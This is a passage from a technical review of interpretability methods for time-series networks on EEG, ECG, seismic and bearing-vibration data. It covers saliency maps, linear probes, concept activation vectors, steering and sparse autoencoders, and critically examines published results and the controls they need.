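In EEG, activity that experts consider informative can have a low amplitude. When a person moves a hand, slow rhythms (the alpha and beta bands, roughly 7 to 30 Hz) weaken over the part of the brain that controls the movement, on the opposite side of the head. Activity above about 50 Hz, known as high gamma, strengthens there. High gamma is very faint on the scalp, so a map that followed amplitude would not show it.

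In 2017, Schirrmeister and colleagues trained convolutional networks to recognise movements from raw EEG. They randomly changed the strength of each frequency at each electrode and correlated these changes with changes in the networks' output. The networks used all three bands, and the effects appeared on the scalp maps where neuroscientists would expect them. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map on a QRS complex, because high gamma has a very low amplitude and because the researchers changed the signal and observed the response. The experiment doesn't show which units inside the network respond to each rhythm. The EEG study described earlier addresses that question by tracing the responses to phase and amplitude from layer to layer.

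Earthquake recordings are more like ECGs. A seismometer first records the fast P-waves (unrelated to the heart's P-wave), then the slower and usually larger S-waves. In 2023, Majstorović and colleagues examined a network that separated 25-second recordings of earthquakes from noise with 97% accuracy. They combined feature maps, relevance propagation and activation maximisation, which they called backward optimisation. The results showed that the network had learned to locate the earthquake within the recording, although it had not been given the earthquake's position. The researchers could link some of what it had learned to the P- and S-waves and to the frequency content of earthquakes. In other respects, it detected earthquakes differently from a human analyst.

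The base-rate objection applies to the relevance maps here, since an earthquake usually has the largest amplitude in the window. Backward optimisation is less open to this objection because, as with the gravitational-wave network, the search can start without a real event whose outline the result could copy. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses is therefore more convincing than agreement between several methods that all multiply by the signal.

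### Selected examples, errors and discoveries

Anyone who looks through enough recordings can find a convincing heat map. *Distilling knowledge from AI models used to detect heart conditions* (2026) lists the focus on single predictions and the risk of cherry-picking among the weaknesses of ECG explanations. *ECG-XPLAIM* cites a review of explanation methods in cardiology in which 43% of the studies did not assess the quality of their explanations and only 11% involved clinicians. Bender and colleagues' averages over 200 recordings per class and Gumpfer and colleagues' totals are a clear improvement on single examples.

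Some networks are also trained to make their explanations match the criteria. *IECG* (2026) turned diagnostic criteria into heat maps and trained a network's attention to resemble them. This may well lead to better explanations, but because the network was trained to agree with the criteria, its agreement isn't independent evidence that it discovered them.

When a map differs from the guidelines, the network may be using a shortcut, the method may be wrong, or the network may be detecting something that the guidelines leave out. *TRACE* (2026) describes a network that recognises a sudden blockage of a coronary artery. Guidelines concentrate on the ST segment, but the saliency maps also marked the QRS complex and the T-wave. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the blockage changes how the heart muscle activates and recovers, and cite other work describing such changes.

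That is medically plausible, but Gumpfer and colleagues' networks for ischaemia suggest a simpler explanation, that the method favours parts of the signal with large amplitude. On those networks, the methods that follow amplitude also highlighted the R peak and the T-wave, and largely passed over the ST segment between them. The same heat map could therefore come from a discovery or from this bias. Researchers are more likely to miss the bias when the marked region makes medical sense.

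*Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* concerns a possible discovery of this kind. In earlier work, heat maps for a network that distinguished men's ECGs from women's had highlighted one feature, which gave cardiologists new medical knowledge. Results for other tasks were less encouraging, so this follow-up examined whether heat maps help to interpret sex differences. Guidelines can't establish whether such a feature really differs between the sexes, but cardiologists can measure it in new recordings. If it does differ, the discovery is valid even if the heat map misrepresented what the network had used.

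## Probing layers for named concepts

A saliency map cannot show whether a network measures the width of the QRS complex. An analyst can instead check whether one layer's activations contain information about the width by using a probe, a simple model trained to predict the width from those activations.

### Fitting a linear probe

The procedure has four steps:

1. Freeze the trained network's weights and run recordings through it for which the concept is known, such as the heart rate or the presence of a trend.
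2. Collect one layer's activations, usually averaged over time, so that each recording gives one list of numbers *z*.
3. On some of the recordings, fit a linear model that predicts the concept, *ĉ* = *w* · *z* + *b*.
4. Measure its error on the remaining recordings, then repeat the procedure for every other layer.

For a numeric concept, the error is usually the mean squared difference between *ĉ* and the true value. For a yes-or-no concept, a common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random recording with the concept above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

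The probe is linear so that it cannot do much computation of its own. For example, if the data are four signals of two samples each and the concept is "the signal changes", no weighted sum of the two raw samples separates the changing signals from the constant ones. The table shows what happens after a ReLU layer with two filters, either the rise and fall filters [-1, 1] and [1, -1] or filters with arbitrary weights, [0.5, -0.8] and [-0.3, 0.9].

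| Signal | Does it change? | Rise and fall filters | Arbitrary filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 0 | 0, 0.9 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1 | no | 0, 0 | 0, 0.6 |

A probe that adds the activations of the rise and fall filters and checks whether the sum exceeds 0.5 is always right. The layer has made the concept linearly accessible, which it was not in the raw signal.

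### Controls

The arbitrary filters do just as well. Twice the first activation plus the second gives 0, 0.9, 1.0 and 0.6 for the four signals, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them perfectly. A high score can therefore come from the network's layout rather than its training, so the analyst should also fit the same probe to an untrained copy with random weights. Other methods for finding concepts in activations need this control too. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (Yıldırım, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders extract seemingly interpretable features even from untrained transformers.

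Shuffling the labels tests for a different problem, which is information leaking between the recordings used to fit the probe and those held out. If a layer has 768 activations, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of up to 769 recordings, so its accuracy on the recordings used for fitting doesn't show whether the layer represents the concept. On held-out recordings, a probe fitted to shuffled labels should do no better than chance. If it does better, information is leaking. For instance, if segments from one patient are in both sets and all of them keep the same shuffled label, the probe can score well by recognising the patient.

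The last control gives the probe the raw signal or a few simple statistics instead of activations. Choi, Shook and Dubrawski (2026), in *Non-Stationarity in the Embedding Space of Time Series Foundation Models*, used it on Chronos-2, MOMENT and TOTEM. These foundation models are large networks pretrained on many signals and reused for several tasks. They generated series of 128 samples that either stayed stable or contained a shift in the mean, a change in variance or a trend, and trained a linear probe to classify the type from each model's activations.

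When the changes were strong, probes on all three models did well, but so did a classifier given only summary statistics, so we learn little about the models from the probes' success. At full strength, the mean moved by 0.2 to 0.6, about 3 to 8 times the series' ordinary standard deviation. As the changes became weaker, the classifiers based on statistics deteriorated faster than the probes on Chronos-2 and MOMENT, while TOTEM failed earlier. Chronos-2 and MOMENT therefore made information accessible that the statistics missed. Better statistics might still match the probes. The shifts in mean and variance always came halfway through the series, so comparing the two halves would be a strong baseline.

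### What is decodable, and at which layer

The clearest figures for ECGs come from *CADENCE* (Duan, Al-Kindi and Naik, 2026), which probed a six-layer transformer for 16 diagnoses and tested the probes on patients whose recordings were not used to fit them. The mean AUROC rose from 0.805 at the first layer to 0.929 at the sixth, and probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder did slightly better, at 0.946. The best single activation for each diagnosis averaged only 0.78 at the sixth layer, so most diagnoses correspond to a direction across many activations rather than to one unit.

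*ECG-Soup* (2025) reports that the final layers of another ECG transformer were not the most useful for classification. It suggests that these layers prepare the representation for reconstructing the original signal, the model's pretraining task, and lose some of the relations between waves that the middle layers had assembled. An analyst who probes only the last layer could wrongly conclude that such a network has not learned a concept.

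Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) tested more basic concepts in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*. They generated seven kinds of series from known parameters, such as the slope of a trend or the size of a jump in level, and used probes to predict these parameters from each layer of Chronos and MOMENT. For most concepts, the error stopped falling after the second layer, but changes in variance became easier to recover in deeper layers. Frequency and time-warping (the local stretching of a wave) were the hardest to recover. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT on every concept.

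Squared error depends on the units of the parameter, so the ranking of concepts is fair only if the parameters have comparable ranges. A layer can also score poorly on a concept even when it contains the relevant information. For example, a unit tuned to 10 Hz responds strongly at 10 Hz and weakly at 5 Hz and 15 Hz, so its activation carries information about frequency that a linear fit cannot recover. Pandey and colleagues attribute the difficulty to non-linear encoding.

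Their results for series that combine two concepts are harder to reconcile. They report that probes fitted on single concepts got worse on the combinations, but in Chronos, adding the averaged activations for two separate concepts gave nearly the same list of numbers as the combined series did, with a cosine similarity close to 1 in most layers. That similarity may be misleading if all the lists share a large common part. For example, [10, 1] and [10, -1] have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second numbers have opposite signs.

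Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, located concepts by position as well as by layer. MOMENT cuts a series into patches, and the researchers fitted a probe for each patch at each layer. They measured the separation between two classes, such as sine waves and constant series, by

(μₛ − μ꜀)² / (σₛ² + σ꜀²)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations in each class. Separating rising from falling trends required only the first and last patches, while separating sine waves from constant series required the entire series. The researchers found no particular place where the model distinguished amplitudes, possibly because it rescales its input.

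The separation values were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the maps show where a concept is clearest but not how clear it is. The task was also very easy. The sine waves had an amplitude of 50 and the constant series had zero variance, so the variance of the raw signal would have separated them perfectly.

### Encoded but not used

The main objection to probing is that a network may never use the information a probe finds. Suppose a network recognises changing signals by adding the outputs of two filters, one that detects rises and one that detects falls. A probe that subtracts one output from the other can tell a rising signal from a falling one without error. But a rise and a fall of the same size produce the same class score, so the direction of the change is encoded in the network but doesn't affect its classification.

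Real networks probably contain a lot of unused information, because early layers preserve much of the input and a foundation model's pretraining task may require details that a later classifier doesn't need. For example, *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) found that the final encoder layer of a forecasting model had the largest share of features with a recognisable meaning, 59.8%, but that removing features there left the forecasts as good as before or better.

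### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues introduced a method in 2018 that connects the probe to the network's output. It is called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, and they first used it for questions such as whether stripes matter when an image classifier recognises a zebra. The analyst collects examples with the concept and examples without it, and fits a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The concept activation vector *v* is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the examples with the concept. For a recording *x* with activations *a*(*x*), the sensitivity of the score for class *k* is

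*S*(*x*) = ∇*hₖ*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

where *hₖ* is the part of the network that turns this layer's activations into the class score. *S*(*x*) is positive if a small step along *v* raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's recordings for which it does:

TCAV = (number of recordings in class *k* with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of recordings in class *k*)

Because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, a concept the network barely uses can get a perfect score. In the example, the vector for "rising" is [1, -1]/√2. If the class score is 1.01 times the rise plus the fall, the sensitivity is only 0.007, but it is positive for every signal, so the TCAV score is 1. The TCAV score is also 1 if the class score is the rise minus the fall, although the sensitivity is then 1.41 and the class score depends entirely on the direction of the change.

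A vector fitted to meaningless examples can also get an extreme score by chance. The analyst therefore fits many vectors to randomly chosen recordings and checks whether the concept's scores differ from theirs. In *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023) used 50 random sets and compared the scores with a rank test, corrected for the number of comparisons. They avoided the original method's *t*-test because the scores were clearly not normally distributed.

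### Seizures and fist movements

Madsen and colleagues examined a version of BENDR, a model pretrained on unlabelled EEG. Although the paper's title mentions a transformer, this version omits it and classifies the output of the convolutional layers. They trained the model to detect seizures (balanced accuracy 0.73) and to distinguish left from right fist movements (0.83). They tested concepts at five points in the network.

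For seizures, the concepts came from EEG segments that experts had labelled. Two kinds of repeating epileptic discharge, one widespread and one confined to part of the brain, counted towards a seizure prediction at nearly all of the five points probed in the network. A third pattern, the spike and slow wave, did so only in the convolutional encoder. Later layers may filter this pattern out, or they may still represent it but no longer along a single direction.

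For fist movements, Madsen and colleagues defined concepts by brain area and frequency. They estimated each area's activity from resting recordings and selected four-second windows in which one area's alpha rhythm was most unusual. For the left fist, the movement and touch area of the right hemisphere, the expected side for the left hand, had significantly positive scores at all five points. The same area on the left had negative or non-significant scores, and the primary visual cortex had no significant scores on either side. But the researchers selected windows by the absolute size of the deviation, so the concept includes both stronger and weaker alpha rhythms. The result therefore does not show that the network learned to detect the weakening that neuroscientists expect.

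As a check on the method, they also used the classes themselves as concepts. Recordings of left-fist movements counted for the class "left fist" and recordings of right-fist movements counted against it. Any reasonably accurate classifier should pass this check. This is a problem for studies whose concepts are close to the diagnosis, because their positive results may show only that the classifier is accurate.

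### Diagnostic criteria as concepts

Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, tested five concepts on two convolutional networks trained on the PTB-XL database. Three were diagnostic criteria:

- a QRS complex wider than 120 milliseconds, for left bundle branch block
- a Sokolow-Lyon index above 3.5 millivolts, for a thickened left chamber (the index adds the height of the R-wave in V5 to the depth of the S-wave in V1)
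- abnormal Q-waves, the small dips before the R peak, for an old heart attack

The other two concepts were an age over 75 and female sex.

The researchers set stricter rules than most. They trained each network ten times to guard against results that hold for only one training run. They fitted ten vectors per run, which gave 100 scores for each combination of concept, layer and diagnosis. They interpreted a result only if the linear classifier identified the concept with more than 70% accuracy, and the middle half of the scores spanned less than 0.25 and excluded 0.5.

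Each criterion raised the score for its own diagnosis in almost all the layers tested, in both networks. A wide QRS complex and abnormal Q-waves also lowered the score for a normal ECG. The Sokolow-Lyon index did not do so consistently, which makes sense because many healthy people exceed its limit. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the networks use cardiologists' rules.

The evidence for this is weaker than the consistency suggests. Many patients with such a wide QRS complex have a bundle branch block, and their recordings also tend to show its other signs, such as the deep S-wave in V1. The vector for "wide QRS" may therefore represent the diagnosis as a whole, in which case the class score would rise along it even if the network never measured the width. Comparing wide and narrow complexes among patients with the same diagnosis would be a better test.

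The results for age and sex raise the same problem but are useful for auditing. The vector for female sex raised the score for a normal ECG in both networks, which partly reflects the different shares of normal ECGs among men and women in the database. TCAV gives some evidence that the diagnosis depends on a patient's sex, whereas a probe could show only that the network encodes it.

### Simulated bearing faults

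Simulated signals can separate a concept from everything that usually accompanies it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* used simulated bursts of decaying high-frequency ringing plus noise. The bursts recurred at the fault frequency in the examples with the concept and at a random frequency in the others, while everything else varied in the same way in both sets. The researchers fitted ten vectors in the layer just before the output, each from 200 examples with the concept and 200 without. They did this for five types of network trained on recordings from Case Western Reserve University and Paderborn University.

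Only two of the five network types, ResNet and DenseNet, separated the simulated concepts clearly. The researchers calculated TCAV scores only for these two, because a vector that fails to separate the examples doesn't represent the concept. All five types were highly accurate on the Case Western recordings, so a network can diagnose these faults without a linear encoding of the fault frequency.

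The Paderborn recordings of artificially damaged bearings provide the best example of a concept that a network encodes without using. Both networks separated the fault frequencies from random ones, but most TCAV scores were near or well below 50%. The researchers conclude that the networks relied on other patterns. Alternatively, the vectors, which came from idealised signals, may not fit the activations from real recordings.

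With realistic damage, DenseNet scored about 80% for outer-ring faults and much less for inner-ring faults. It also recognised 89% of outer-ring faults but only 60% of inner-ring ones. The researchers suggest that it makes little use of the inner ring's fault frequency. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one network and two kinds of fault. The scores may also be less precise than they look. If only a weighted sum separates the chosen layer from the class score, the gradient is the same for every recording and each vector scores either 0 or 100%. An average of 80% would then mean that eight of the ten vectors pointed towards the class.

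### Erasing and steering

A more direct reply to the objection about unused information is to change the activations and observe the output. To erase a concept, the analyst removes the part of the activations that lies along its vector:

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*) *v*

where *v* has length 1. For a signal with a rise of 2 and a fall of 0, erasing the vector for "rising" changes the activations from [2, 0] to [1, 1]. If the class score is 1.01 times the rise plus the fall, it drops only from 2.02 to 2.01. If the score is the rise minus the fall, it drops from 2 to 0. The TCAV score was 1 in both cases, so erasing reveals a difference that TCAV misses. It can mislead too, because removing a direction for old age from an ECG network may also remove part of the evidence for the diseases that are common in old people.

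Steering adds a concept instead. Wiliński and colleagues took the median activations for sine waves, subtracted the median activations for constant series, and added a multiple λ of the difference to each layer while the model processed a new series:

*hᵢ* ← *hᵢ* + λ*Sᵢ*

Here *hᵢ* stands for the activations of layer *i* and *Sᵢ* for the difference. With λ = 1 in MOMENT and about 0.1 in Chronos, a constant input produced a periodic output. Other differences added a trend, or both a trend and a periodic pattern. Steering a single patch was not enough to produce these effects.

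The researchers also steered real heartbeats. They took 30 that a classifier using MOMENT's activations had correctly labelled normal, and added to their activations the difference between those of typical abnormal and typical normal beats. The classifier then labelled all 30 abnormal. This result was almost guaranteed, because adding the full difference to a typical normal beat gives it the activations of a typical abnormal one. It also doesn't identify the concept involved, since the difference includes everything that distinguishes the two groups.

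The periodic outputs are better evidence, because the model had to turn the added activations into a wave. They show that pushing the activations along the direction can control the output. Erasing the direction is a better test of whether the model relies on it for ordinary inputs. Both interventions need a random direction of the same length as a control, since any large enough change may disturb the output.

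### Training components to match concepts

Instead of searching for concepts afterwards, a designer can train a network to represent them in known places. van Sprang, Acar and Zuidema (2024), in *Enforcing Interpretability in Time Series Transformers*, did this with Autoformer, a forecasting transformer. In one layer, they trained one component to resemble the output of a simple linear forecasting model and another to resemble the hour of the day, and left a third free. The training loss was

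*L* = (1 − α) × forecasting error + α × (1 − average similarity)

with α = 0.3. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the recordings that look alike to the component also look alike in terms of the concept. The researchers also removed the connection that would have let information bypass these components.

The forecasts remained about as accurate as before on most of the six datasets. When the timestamps in the data shifted, the researchers could correct for the shift without retraining by editing the component for the hour, which is some evidence that the network uses that component as intended. However, the loss rewards resemblance to a concept without requiring an exact match, so a component can also carry other information, and the free component can carry anything.

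### Concepts without a label

Every method in this section requires someone to name the concept first and find or simulate examples of it. If a network recognises atrial fibrillation by the electrical interference of one hospital's machines, probes for P-waves and heart rate may still succeed, and the interference will stay hidden unless someone thinks to test for it. Duan and colleagues use this argument to justify learning a dictionary of features from the activations without labels, and *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* applies the same approach to foundation models.

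## Finding features without labels by clustering and sparse autoencoders

In concept extraction, a program looks for recurring patterns in a trained network's activations, and a person then tries to name them, so no one has to name a concept in advance. For time series, researchers have mainly tried clustering the activations or training a sparse autoencoder on them.

### Clustering time steps

Holzapfel and colleagues developed CENDRe for convolutional networks, as a successor to their earlier method ECLAD-ts. It works in five steps:

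1. Stretch the feature maps of several layers to the same length, and join all their values at time *t* into one list, the descriptor *zₜ*.
2. Sort the descriptors from many recordings into 50 small clusters, then merge clusters with similar centres into 2 to 10 concepts. The program chooses the number of concepts that gives the best separation between them.
3. Give each time step a presence score for its concept.
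4. Calculate how the average presence score responds to each input sample, and keep the positive values as a mask. A virtual inspection layer gives the same concept a mask over frequencies.
5. Multiply the mask by the gradient of a class score and add up the products. The average over recordings, rescaled so that the largest value has size 1, is the concept's importance for that class.

The presence score compares a descriptor's similarity to its nearest cluster centre μ with its average similarity to the centres μ′ of all the other concepts:

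ρ(*t*) = *s*(*zₜ*, μ) − average of *s*(*zₜ*, μ′), where *s*(*z*, μ) = 1/(1 + ‖*z* − μ‖)

In the spike example, the filters for rises and falls give the descriptor [2, 2] at the peak. If one concept has its centre at [2, 2] and the other, "flat", has its centre at [0, 0], the presence score at the peak is 1 − 1/3.83 = 0.74. One step earlier, the descriptor is [1, 0], which is nearer to [0, 0], so that step belongs to the "flat" concept, but with a score of only 1/2 − 1/3.24 = 0.19.

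ECLAD-ts clusters the same descriptors, but the analyst must set the number of concepts. It also locates a concept by stretching low-resolution maps back to the length of the input, which ignores the width of the receptive field. CENDRe avoids this problem by using gradients to locate concepts. However, its importance score measures only how much two gradients overlap, and it does not test whether removing a concept changes the prediction.

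### Planted shapes and frequency bands

Holzapfel and colleagues tested the method on synthetic signals of 400 samples. In one group of datasets, the class depended on a square, triangle or half-ellipse 40 samples long, placed at random in noisy slow waves. In another, it depended on which narrow frequency band contained extra waves. They trained InceptionTime, ResNet and DenseNet networks on each dataset with 11 random seeds. They also tested MultiVISION, which clusters the stretches of signal that produce a network's strongest activations.

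The representation score measures how much of the best-matching mask lies on each planted pattern. The importance score measures how well the masks match any planted pattern, giving more weight to the concepts the method rates as important.

| | Representation | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| CENDRe, shapes | 0.651 | 0.792 |
| ECLAD-ts, shapes | 0.741 | 0.556 |
| MultiVISION, shapes | 0.525 | 0.722 |
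| CENDRe, frequency bands | 0.510 | 0.792 |

A mask that marks every sample equally gives a baseline for these scores. Holzapfel and colleagues count the absence of a shape as a pattern too, because a network can learn to detect it. A shape fills a tenth of the signal, so the uniform mask has 10% of its total on the shape and at least 90% on the shape's absence. It would get a representation score of about 0.5 and an importance score of at least 0.9. The same calculation for the frequency bands also gives about 0.5, so CENDRe's 0.510 there is no better than the uniform mask's score, even though the published examples show clear peaks in the right bands.

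A lower representation score need not mean a worse explanation. In one example, where a class contained a square, ECLAD-ts marked the whole square, while CENDRe put most weight on the corners. Holzapfel and colleagues suggest that the network had learned only part of the planted pattern and that CENDRe correctly showed this. This is plausible because a square differs most from a slow wave at its corners. However, they infer the network's behaviour from the mask they are trying to validate. An independent test would be to smooth the corners, leave the flat top in place, and check whether the prediction changes.

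The random seed explained 70% of the variance in CENDRe's representation score, averaged over four datasets, while the number of small clusters explained only 2%. Holzapfel and colleagues use this to show that analysts need not worry much about the number of clusters. It is also a reason for some caution about concepts from a single run. The seed affects the network's training as well as the extraction, so part of the variation may reflect real differences between networks. The scores varied only modestly, with standard deviations between about 0.03 and 0.07 on each shape dataset.

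### Fault rates or resonances

On bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University, the concepts found in an InceptionTime network mostly separated by class. One had a sharp peak near 2,000 Hz at the motor's drive end and weaker activity near 250 and 1,000 Hz at the fan end. Two others had bands between roughly 800 and 1,000 Hz. Holzapfel and colleagues say these bands expose "characteristic fault frequencies", but they do not calculate those frequencies.

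This is easy to check from the bearings' dimensions. The drive-end bearing has nine balls, each 0.3126 inches in diameter, on a circle 1.537 inches across. The fan-end bearing has eight balls, each 0.2656 inches in diameter, on a circle 1.122 inches across. The motor turned at about 1,730 to 1,797 revolutions a minute, or 28.8 to 29.95 a second. The formulas for the two rings were given earlier. A pit in a ball strikes both rings each time the ball turns, which gives (*D*/*d*) × (1 − (*d*/*D*)²) × *f* bursts a second.

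| Damaged part | Drive end, bursts a second | Fan end, bursts a second |
|---|---|---|
| Outer ring | 103–107 | 88–91 |
| Ball | 136–141 | 115–119 |
| Inner ring | 156–162 | 143–148 |

The bands near 1,000 and 2,000 Hz are at least six times any of these rates, so they are not fault rates. Regular bursts also produce energy at multiples of their rate, but a network that relied on those multiples should produce a row of peaks about 100 to 160 Hz apart, and the windows were long enough to separate them.

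The bands are more likely to be resonances, the frequencies at which parts of the machine ring when something strikes them. In a second dataset, from Paderborn University, Holzapfel and colleagues place bands between 0.6 and 10 kHz in the "structural-resonance region". Engineers inspect such regions to measure how often the ringing recurs. A network might instead detect the strength or pitch of the ringing, which depends on the machine and might not carry over to another.

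CENDRe's frequency mask can't distinguish these possibilities. It also multiplies each gradient by the signal's frequency content, so strong frequencies tend to stand out whatever the network does. Comparing the mask with the plain spectrum would show how much this matters. An experimenter could test whether the network measures the fault rate by changing the spacing of the bursts without changing the ringing. The earlier work with simulated vibration concepts gives some reason to expect that it doesn't, because three of the five network types in that work diagnosed the Case Western recordings accurately without separating the fault frequencies.

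### Superposition

CENDRe assigns each time step to one concept, but a layer may represent several at once. A layer may even represent more features than it has units, which is called superposition. This works as long as few of the features are active together.

Suppose a layer has two units and represents three patterns, A, B and C, by three directions 120 degrees apart: [1, 0], [-0.5, 0.87] and [-0.5, -0.87]. If only A is present, the activations are [1, 0]. Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which identifies A. If A and B occur together, the dot products for A and B are only 0.5 each. If all three occur, the activations cancel to [0, 0], the same as when no pattern is present.

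The first unit responds to all three patterns and the second responds to B and C, so an analyst who looked at the units one at a time would be confused. The analyst has to look for directions that don't line up with the units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions by learning to rebuild a layer's activations *x* from a few entries in a large dictionary. The encoder calculates how strongly each dictionary feature is active, and the decoder adds up the corresponding directions:

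*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vz* + *c*

Here *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are learned numbers, and each column of *V* is one feature's direction. A common training loss, which Yıldırım uses, is

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ|*zⱼ*|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises activity in the dictionary. The columns of *V* must have length 1, since otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking *z* and enlarging *V*. In the three-pattern example, feature A alone is enough to reconstruct the activations [1, 0], but the penalty makes its value slightly too small, 1 − λ/2 instead of 1.

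A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* most active features for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, keeping the *Bk* largest values across all *B* inputs. For example, if *k* = 2 and two inputs have feature values (5, 4, 3, 0.5) and (2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1), TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first and 2 and 0.4 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and only 2 from the second, so an input with more strongly active features can keep more of them. A drawback is that a recording's active features depend slightly on which other recordings are in the batch.

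These objectives do not reward features for being meaningful to a cardiologist. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) defines the task as finding the dictionary that allows the sparsest accurate representation. Whether the dictionary's entries match concepts has to be tested empirically.

### A dictionary for ECGs

Duan and colleagues built CADENCE from an ECG foundation model called CSFM, which splits each ten-second recording into 1,200 pieces, each covering 100 milliseconds of one lead. They trained a BatchTopK autoencoder with 8,192 features on the activations for nine million pieces from 150,000 ECGs. On average, 128 features were active at a time. The autoencoder reproduced 96.8% of the variance in the last layer. About 21% of its features were dead, meaning they almost never became active.

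To learn what a feature responds to, the researchers took its highest activation in each recording and measured how well this value separated ECGs with a given diagnosis from those without it. The best feature for each of 16 diagnoses had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.78 for the best of the layer's 768 raw dimensions. For abnormal wave shapes and intervals, the figures were 0.90 for features and 0.83 for raw dimensions. The diagnostic labels came from keywords in machine-written reports, so these scores measure how well the features match another program's diagnoses.

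Some features respond in places that make medical sense. One for atrial fibrillation (AUROC 0.95) activates on the trembling baseline between QRS complexes. Another responds to premature beats and the pause after them, but not to the normal beats around them. The diagnoses with the weakest features were a thickened left chamber (0.68) and low QRS voltage (0.71). Both depend on the height of the waves in millivolts, but the researchers had rescaled every lead to the same spread before giving it to the model. These features may therefore be weak because the model never received the original wave heights.

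Duan and colleagues also had a language model describe 1,000 features from the waveforms that activated them most. The model then predicted the features' activations on other waveforms from its descriptions alone. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.65. This is useful evidence of response and, to some extent, of selectivity. But the result doesn't describe the whole dictionary, because the 1,000 features came from a pool of 2,991 that had passed several filters. One filter removed features spread over many leads, because almost all the descriptions that failed in a pilot belonged to such features.

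### Choosing the best of 8,192

Duan and colleagues chose the best dictionary feature and the best raw dimension for a diagnosis on the full test set, then reported their scores on the same recordings. This inflates both scores, because a candidate can score highest partly by chance. The dictionary's score is inflated more because it had over ten times as many candidates.

In a test set of 15,000 ECGs where 4.1% show left bundle branch block, as in the training data, a useless feature's AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.012. The best of 768 independent useless features would score about 0.540, and the best of 8,192 about 0.547. For ST depression, a rarer label at 1.3%, the figures are 0.57 and 0.58. Having more features to choose from therefore gives the dictionary a chance advantage of only about 0.01, a tenth of the gap between 0.88 and 0.78.

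A set of 8,192 directions is also more likely than a smaller set to include one that really lies close to the direction for a diagnosis, even if the directions are random. The researchers compared their features with random noise, which scored about 0.5, but not with a random dictionary applied to the same activations. Without that comparison, the gap does not show that training the autoencoder found the model's own features.

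The comparison of probes is also uneven because the dictionary probe received each feature's maximum over the recording, while the raw probe received each dimension's mean over all times and leads. A single premature beat can set the maximum but hardly changes the mean. Consistent with this, the dictionary's advantage was larger for premature beats (0.946 against 0.915) than for atrial fibrillation (0.974 against 0.973), which usually affects the whole recording. Using the same summary for both probes would show how much of the advantage remains.

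### What the ablations establish

Duan and colleagues next tested whether single features affect predictions. They trained linear predictors for four targets on the last layer's average activations. For each target, they found the feature that contributed most to the predictor's score, set it to zero in 80 confidently recognised recordings, and decoded the result back into activations. The score, in log-odds, fell by 0.62 for left bundle branch block, 0.40 for a wide QRS complex, 0.36 for age and 0.27 for death within a year. Removing a random feature or a feature for atrial fibrillation left the scores unchanged.

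For a linear predictor, this outcome is almost guaranteed. The decoder adds the features' directions together, and the predictor takes a weighted sum of the result, so removing a feature lowers the score by exactly that feature's contribution. The researchers picked the feature with the largest contribution and compared it with an atrial fibrillation feature whose direction had no effect on the predictor. The experiment does measure the size of the effect, which is modest. A fall of 0.62 in the score would lower a probability of 0.95 to 0.91.

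The researchers trained the predictor separately from the foundation model, CSFM, on CSFM's last layer. The ablations therefore show which features the predictor uses, but they do not show whether CSFM uses those features in its own computation.

### Six models and 450 autoencoders

*ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) provides the missing comparison with random dictionaries. Its two authors, who also worked on CADENCE, trained 450 autoencoders, covering six ECG foundation models, five depths, five dictionary sizes and three random seeds. For each of 49 measurements, such as heart rate or QRS duration, they chose the feature that correlated most strongly with it on training recordings, then measured the correlation on test recordings from other patients.

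The table shows the average size of the test correlation over all measurements and depths, for dictionaries of 6,144 features.

| Model | Best raw dimension | Best autoencoder feature | Best random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIAC-FM | 0.377 | 0.320 | 0.232 |
| CSFM | 0.301 | 0.266 | 0.190 |
| ECG-FM | 0.385 | 0.321 | 0.243 |
| ECG-JEPA | 0.421 | 0.342 | 0.290 |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.325 | 0.265 | 0.231 |
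| ST-MEM | 0.379 | 0.311 | 0.245 |

Training the autoencoder raised the mean correlation by only 0.034 to 0.088 over random dictionaries of the same size. The gain is consistent across models, so the autoencoders found some structure, but random directions account for most of the correlation. In every model, the best raw dimension did better than the best autoencoder feature, although there were eight times as many autoencoder features to choose from. A linear model using all the raw dimensions reached 0.65 to 0.77, so most of the information about these measurements is spread over many dimensions.

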